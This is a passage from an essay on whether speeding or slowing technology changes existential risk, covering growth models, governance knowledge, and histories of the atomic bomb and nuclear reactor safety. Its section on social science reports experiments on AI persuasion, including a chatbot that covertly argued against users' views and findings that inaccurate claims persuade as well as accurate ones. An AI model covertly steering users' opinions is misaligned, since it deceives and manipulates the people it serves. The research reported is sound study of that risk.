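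Tomasik accepts that a richer world will be more reflective, but replies that this benefit comes from being rich, not from becoming rich quickly. He argues that the important question is how wise people will be when they reach a given level of technology. If wisdom rises in step with technology, people will be equally wise at that level whether they reach it in 50 years or in 100. Faster general growth then brings forward both the problems and the ability to solve them, and does little to change the balance between them.

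Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a burst of progress that leaves every field one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. People would enjoy better lives sooner. The burst's long-run value would depend on whether it also brought the end of humanity forward by a year. Because so little is known about whether it would, the essay suggests either studying the question or favouring some kinds of progress over others.

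The objection holds for research whose helpful and harmful results cannot be separated. A better method for reading viral genomes helps both vaccine makers and weapon makers, and nobody can give it to only one. But the balance between whole fields is partly a matter of choice, as the early years of the National Science Foundation showed.

### Does slower growth prolong other dangers?

Delaying a technology also prolongs any other danger it would have removed. Suppose the technology in the example above would also end a separate risk of 0.5% a year, perhaps from natural pandemics. Delaying it by ten years while governance work continued would mean ten more years of the natural risk and ten fewer of the new one. The total chance of catastrophe would be about 14%, which is lower than 18.2% but higher than 9.6%. If the natural risk were above 1% a year, the delay would do more harm than good.

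Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop a more general version of this objection. They are concerned with existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly danger *δ* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the total risk added up over time:

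*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The second integral adds up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. It divides the danger at each level by the speed at which society passes through that level. Faster progress therefore means less total risk, much as a driver is safer spending less time on a road with falling rocks.

This holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because a society that stays at any level with a constant danger will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a setback that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

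A second version of the model explains why the danger might fall. New technology always adds to the risk, but society can reduce it by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a process or paying for pandemic detection. Poor societies have urgent uses for their money. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share on safety. The danger therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption declines fairly quickly as people get richer.

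Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949. In it, the danger reaches about 0.1% a year by the present and peaks roughly 25 years later. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden jump ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures come from assumptions chosen for the illustration, so they are not a forecast.

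The model is a good argument against slowing everything down, but a much weaker one against the claim that uneven progress is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any general change of speed. They also give an example in which faster technology is disastrous. In it, the danger at time *t* is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², which represents policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, the total risk is finite when *k* is below 1, so humanity may survive, but infinite when *k* is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether safety relies more on wealth, which growth brings sooner, or on things that take a certain number of years, such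 as building trust between governments.

The model's main policy results also assume that a planner makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from the best available.

If each new technology carries a fixed transition risk however quickly it arrives, faster progress only brings the same risks forward. But if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster progress can increase the total risk. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner), in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that the safest growth rate may then be finite but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.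 Its abstract describes the safest rate as typically positive and possibly high.

Critics have questioned whether survival in the very long run is the right measure. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a reply to the model, suggests that stagnation might be better if the danger is low today but would rise very high before falling. A constant risk of 0.01% a year would eventually end in catastrophe, but only after 10,000 years on average. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer that to a period of much greater danger, but somebody who hopes for millions of years of civilization could not.

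Earlier growth models also support differential progress more than the debate about speed suggests. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Charles Jones's 2016 model lets inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety. Growth isn't harmful in that model, but work on ordinary technology takes inventors away from safety, so the important decision is how to divide their time.

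### Is the real shortage one of political will?

Some critics think governments already know enough and fail to act. The long delay before American states passed workers' compensation laws fits this view. If such delays are typical, funding more research on governance will produce reports that nobody uses.

Rivalry between countries makes the problem worse. A comment in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered may lead countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This argument also weakens the paper's growth model, in which wealth leads to caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar exception for lack of coordination. It adds that people may spend too little on safety if they settle the values of a powerful AI before they realize that growth has become dangerous.

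The best reply is that political will often depends on knowledge. A government may refuse to give up a weapon because it cannot check that its rival has done the same. A reliable method of inspection lets it safely agree to more, even if its leaders are no more generous than before. Evidence of danger can also create public pressure to act. Tomasik grants that donors, lobbyists and opinion polls constrain politicians, but thinks ideas still have some influence on what voters and donors want.

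This reply does not apply if officials understood a danger, had a workable rule and could check that others were obeying it, because in that case a lack of knowledge does not explain why they failed to act.

### Social science can do harm too

The argument would also fail if faster social science were as dangerous as faster physics. Tomasik suggests that forecasting tournaments and prediction markets might improve public decisions, but wonders whether armed forces could use them in ways that speed up arms races. Research on persuasion raises the same problem. Recent experiments with AI show that it has advanced considerably, and its findings about what changes people's minds are as useful to propagandists as to health campaigns.

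*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best of them could win £1,000.

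| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which a dishonest campaign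 could exploit immediately.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

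The experiments also relied on people agreeing to a long conversation with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

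Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This objection applies to results such as those in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have appeared outside them. Hidden persuasion could still matter in a very close election, or if it worked better on subjects that people care less about.

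The same knowledge has good uses. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations in which an AI supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points on average. An AI told to persuade without evidence was much less effective. Defences may also be possible. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped protect participants who read it before talking to a persuasive AI. *Just the Facts* found that the AI was not clearly less persuasive when participants knew it would try to persuade them, so warnings may work better against some kinds of persuasion than others.

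These results weaken the case for speeding up all of social science more than the case for governance knowledge, which is a narrower category. A study of how to inspect laboratories is mainly useful for safety, unlike a study of how to persuade voters, though both are social science. Even inspection research has some dual use, because cheats can use a description of what inspectors look for to decide what to hide. Funders of social science therefore have to consider who else could use the results, as they would with a study of viruses.

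### What historical evidence would count

Researchers can test the premises against history, although the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a technology was safe. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, the world would still have about an 82% chance of avoiding one over 20 years of exposure. Near misses, accident records and documents showing what officials knew are more informative than the final outcome.

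| Question about the case | Evidence that supports the argument | Evidence that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Which arrived first? | The dangerous capability came years before adequate means of governing it | The means of governing it were ready in time |
| What was missing? | Decision-makers lacked an assessment of the risk, a workable rule or a way to verify an agreement | They had all of these and chose not to act |
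| Could people have learned it earlier? | Theory, models or small trials could have supplied the missing knowledge | Only accidents or long use could have revealed it |
| Did the gap cause danger? | Accidents, near misses or arms races occurred during the gap and became rarer once governance improved | The danger was slight, or better governance did not reduce it |
| Did a delay help? | People used the time to prepare, and the preparations worked | Work on governance stopped as well, or the dangerous research moved elsewhere |
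| What did restraint cost? | Little of value was lost | It prolonged a danger that the technology would have reduced |

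## The atomic bomb: physics first, control afterwards

Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their nuclear weapons until 1972. The bomb therefore appears to have had a long exposure period, although a few physicists saw the danger from the start and American officials had a detailed plan for international control by March 1946. It remains unclear whether governments lacked the knowledge they needed or failed to use what they had.

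### From a patent to a weapon

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, thought of a way to release the energy in atoms. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, each of those might do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and thinks the patent achieved little except to keep Szilard interested in the subject.

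The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the missing reaction, fission, when they discovered in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the process within weeks. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before this discovery. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, three more physicists independently had the idea of a chain reaction within about a week.

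Governments moved more slowly. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a small committee. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter probably made little difference to when the United States built the bomb. He gives more weight to a 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb was practical. The chairman of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists, who learned of it only when a physicist from the British programme came to ask what had happened. Ord puts American spending at $15 million up to September 1942 and $1.8 billion over the next three years. The American programme, called the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

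### The attempt to withhold results

Szilard had wanted secrecy since 1935, when he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried again after the discovery of fission. Szilard, by then in New York, approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

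On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He explained that a bomb might be possible and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold the results back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing. At the end of March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts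 privately.

Two leading British physicists promised their support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite doubting that anyone could keep such important results from military experts. Joliot refused in the first week of April. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
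- If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
- As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting the pact, and he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it.
- A news release had wrongly suggested that an American team had already published his result.

Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began research.

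One laboratory had been enough to defeat the agreement. Ord calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most optimistic about the results, even if everyone else has good reason to wait. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a vote, but Joliot had taken no part in it.

The outbreak of war in September 1939 ended publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, but American and Soviet journals continued to print papers on the subject. In April 1940 an admiral attending the American government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves, but the government did nothing. Szilard had already withheld a paper, and he persuaded several colleagues to do the same. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves.

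In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley on a new element, whose discoverers had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart writes that he found a way to act around the beginning of June. Within a few weeks American censorship was fairly complete, about a year and a half after the discovery of fission.

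### What the secrecy changed

The strongest case for the physicists' secrecy rests on a measurement that Fermi and a student made in the spring of 1940, which showed that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague intervened. German scientists later measured the same property wrongly and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

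Withholding results may have achieved less than Szilard hoped, because rivals did not always notice what was published. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for carbon in a prominent journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Soviet scientists in turn overlooked the Berkeley paper for three years, until their spies' reports led them to the subject.

Katja Grace also wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that his efforts had probably slowed the German project, judging by the odds at the time. The actual effect may have been small, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

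Wellerstein thinks the most important result of the campaign for self-censorship was the first serious system for checking physics papers for security risks. Civilian officials took over this system, and by 1943 it had become part of the army's secrecy regime. Most of the people involved, including military planners, expected the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

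Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies. They obtained a summary of the British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of it. Ord cites estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The secrecy also led Soviet physicists to guess that an American project existed, because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

### Early thinking about control

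In 1939 most people who followed the news could have learned that a bomb might be possible. But Badash found that analysis of what it would mean for morality, science and international relations was "neither widespread nor profound". Among the exceptions were Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain. In 1940 they advised the British government that no effective shelter could protect a large population, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. This was already the central idea of deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

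In 1941 President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking on the subject. He suggests that the government could have asked for their advice while making clear that it was not bound to follow it.

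Secrecy also weakened the assessment of technical risk. In 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might, in theory, set fire to the atmosphere, an extreme transition risk. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it could not happen. They were right, but no outsider checked their work. In 1954 an American test was three times as powerful as scientists at Los Alamos, the main weapons laboratory, had predicted. Ord therefore argues that the chance of a large error in the earlier calculation was too high, given what was at stake. He thinks a second team should have studied the problem independently.

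Bohr raised the question of control with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb, and to begin negotiations that might prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. The second account fits better with the note that Roosevelt and Churchill signed that September, which rejected Bohr's proposal and called for an investigation of his activities.

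In the same month, Bush and the chemist James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections, but gave few details.

Five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote the fullest early analysis, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the United States could not protect itself by keeping the bomb secret, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and that it could not control all the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not guarantee safety either, because a rival that feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to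 ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard for other countries to trust an American offer to give up the weapon. A panel of four other scientists, including Fermi, considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly decided that none would persuade Japan to surrender.

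The Chicago scientists were much less definite about control. They called the problem difficult but "soluble" and offered preliminary suggestions, such as rationing uranium ore. They wrote that statesmen and international lawyers would need to study the rest, but few people who could have done so knew the project existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, serious work on control accelerated only after Hiroshima made the bomb public.

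### The plans of 1946 and their failure

In September 1945 Bush warned President Truman that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". Three months later Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, drafted much of its report. The committee and its consultants worked from January to March 1946.

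The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium supplies and run every plant with a military use. Countries would operate only safer facilities, such as power stations, under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and facilities in stages.

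The plan relied on the mistaken hope that suppliers could treat reactor fuel so that it would still produce power but be very hard to use in weapons. The report acknowledged that the method was not foolproof, and other scientists soon criticized it as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe think people could plausibly have foreseen at the time that it would fail. The report also left open what would happen to existing bombs, probably because Americans disagreed about whether to destroy them or give them to the United Nations.

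Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the new commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the plan considerably. In his version, violators would face swift punishment that members of the Security Council could not veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.

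Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two United Nations committees would then exchange information and supervise the agreement, and the veto would remain. Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret uranium reserves and its secret scientific progress, and that under Baruch's plan it would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

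In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions in practice blocked it. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), the talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy.

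Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the negotiations to fail. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Inspection was a problem even for people who wanted an agreement. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would also have learned where the Soviet facilities were, and American bombers could then have attacked those facilities.

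### What came later

The times in the table start from August 1945. Some basic ideas appeared almost immediately, but the more detailed knowledge and practical safeguards took much longer.

| Development | Date | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for international control | 1946 | 1 |
| First book on deterrence with nuclear weapons, edited by Bernard Brodie | 1946 | 1 |
| Published theory of when deterrence is stable | 1959–60 | 14–15 |
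| Main early works on arms control | 1960–61 | 15–16 |
| Presidential order to fit coded locks to American weapons in Europe | 1962 | 17 |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 1968 | 23 |
| First American-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear weapons | 1972 | 27 |
| First studies of nuclear winter | 1982–83 | 37–38 |

Brodie, an American strategist, argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars. But fear of falling behind could still tempt a country to attack first, as Franck and colleagues had described. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, explained that a country could deter an attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one, however many it owned. The economist Thomas Schelling added that each side is safer when the other also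 feels secure against a surprise attack. By the time Wohlstetter and Schelling published these ideas, the number of nuclear weapons had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

These were dangerous years. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and well-known writers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) notes that President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive, and eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

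Military planners spent decades estimating the damage from blast and radiation without considering that a successful attack might also starve the attacker's own population. Studies of nuclear winter later suggested that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the climate and destroy harvests far from the war. Researchers still disagree about how severe the effect would be.

### Missing knowledge or ignored knowledge?

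Two rival explanations for these delays are that the knowledge needed for control did not yet exist, and that rivalry and secrecy overrode knowledge that did exist. If the first is right, we would expect better information to have changed officials' decisions, and the later measures to have depended on new discoveries. If the second is right, we would expect leaders to have rejected accurate warnings, and simple measures to have been delayed for years without any scientific obstacle.

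The warnings fit the second explanation. Bohr, Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists all foresaw an arms race, and those who estimated its timing were roughly right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrongly expected the Soviet Union to need many more years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. Zaidi and Dafoe report that secrecy rules prevented Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging him effectively. The public believed Groves because it assumed he had seen the most secret information.

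Secrecy also kept knowledge from people who needed it. In January 1946 American military planners planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The knowledge existed but the government had chosen not to share it, so this kind of ignorance does not support the first explanation.

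Verification is the best evidence for the first explanation. In 1946 nobody knew how to check Soviet compliance without the intrusive inspections that Stalin feared. From 1960 reconnaissance satellites let each country photograph the other's missile sites without sending anyone across the border, and the agreements of 1972 relied on them. Before that, American estimates could be very wrong. In the late 1950s the air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg learned in 1961 that American intelligence had found only four.

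Among the other measures, a convincing study of nuclear winter was impossible in 1946 because it required models of the atmosphere and computers to run them. A hotline needed only a teleprinter and a reliable cable, so the delay reflected a lack of urgency or trust. The coded locks required some engineering, but the order to fit them came only after members of Congress had seen how lightly guarded some of the weapons in Europe were. Deterrence theory falls in between. Wohlstetter's argument depended more on careful analysis than on any new discovery, so somebody could probably have worked it out sooner.

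Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan of 1946 without a radical change in circumstances, such as a less ambitious Soviet Union or two sides of equal strength. They suggest that better intelligence might even have made matters worse, because reliable news of Soviet progress could have prompted the American attack that some generals wanted. The second explanation accounts better for the failure in 1946, while the first helps to explain why even more willing governments would have struggled to make an agreement work.

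Many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb joined the project because they believed Hitler might build one first, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. *Are you really in a race?* therefore describes the race as an illusion and argues that it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Ord replies that the fear was reasonable on the evidence available. Germany had started early, had capable physicists and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. He is surprised, though, that Britain and the United States made so little effort to spy on the German project until after the Normandy landings of June 1944.

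At first, then, the Allies lacked information about a rival, and they might have obtained some of it sooner. In late 1944 they learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he heard, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the United States had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan and its future relations with the Soviet Union. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

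A ten-year delay is speculative, because Britain had independently concluded that a bomb was possible and the Soviet Union had a small programme by 1943. But the Soviet programme drew heavily on stolen American work, so a slower American project would probably have slowed it too. Belfield suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953. In that case, the delay would have helped mainly by changing who was negotiating, whether or not anyone had used the time to study control.

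## Nuclear power: a useful technology deployed before its risks were understood

In June 1954 a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, became the first to supply a public electricity grid. Calder Hall in England followed in 1956, although its main purpose was to make plutonium for British weapons, and Shippingport in Pennsylvania started up in December 1957. At the time, nobody could say how often a reactor would have a serious accident. The first thorough estimate appeared in 1975, when more than 50 power reactors were already running in the United States alone.

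### Liability came before probability

Officials knew early on how bad an accident might be. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of every safeguard, could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on the odds of such an accident. The commission put them at about one in a million for each year a reactor ran, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

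Private insurers would not cover losses on that scale, and companies would not build without insurance. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before Shippingport started up. Operators had to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available, and the government added $500 million. The act capped total liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven's damage estimate. It established who would pay for an accident but did little to prevent one. The act was ready on time because the industry needed it, whereas American workers had waited half a century for compensation laws.

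The AEC made slow progress in estimating the odds of a major accident. When Brookhaven updated its study in the mid-1960s, it found that the possible consequences were worse, simply because reactors had become larger. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could conclude only that a major accident would occur no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 trillion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update. It released the papers in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

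Part of this ignorance was a choice. In 1966 safety advisers realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in any radioactive release. In response, the AEC concentrated on making emergency cooling more reliable and moved research money away from the behaviour of molten cores. An industry association said such research was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

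### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the probability and the consequences of accidents. His team relied on fault trees, diagrams that Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American missile programme. A probabilistic risk assessment has five main steps:

1. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each will happen.
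2. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails.
3. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a human mistake. Records of similar equipment supply the probabilities.
4. They multiply the probabilities along every branch that ends in a damaged core, then add up the branches.
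5. They estimate how much radioactive material each kind of accident would release, whom it would harm, and how uncertain the results are.

Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the pumps will fail together once in 10,000 times. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows what happens when analysts add causes they had overlooked.

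| What the analysts include | Chance that cooling fails when needed | Frequency of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps that fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 reactor-years |
| Also a shared fault, such as a manufacturing defect, that stops both pumps once in 1,000 times | About 1 in 900 | Once in about 91,000 reactor-years |
| Also operators who mistakenly switch off working pumps once in 100 times | About 1 in 90 | Once in about 9,000 reactor-years |

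If the containment building then failed in one of every ten such accidents, there would be a large release about once in 90,000 reactor-years. The pumps are equally reliable in all three rows. The estimate changes by a factor of more than 100 because of which causes the analysts thought to include, and calculation cannot reveal any that are missing from the tree.

Rasmussen's team found much the same pattern in real designs. The AEC had expected the study to confirm the figure of one in a million, but the 1974 draft put the chance of a core-damaging accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Small leaks, human error and shared faults contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that designers had focused on. The team also found that most accidents would have fairly limited consequences.

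The AEC had wanted a study that would reassure the public, and this damaged the result. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's summary presented very uncertain probabilities with unjustified confidence. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, accepted the criticism in early 1979 and told its staff to use such methods cautiously.

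The world's power reactors have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents have destroyed or melted the cores of five large reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident. Rasmussen's team studied only two American plants, so the comparison is rough, but their estimate was much closer to the actual rate than the experts' figure of one in a million.

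### Three Mile Island and the operators

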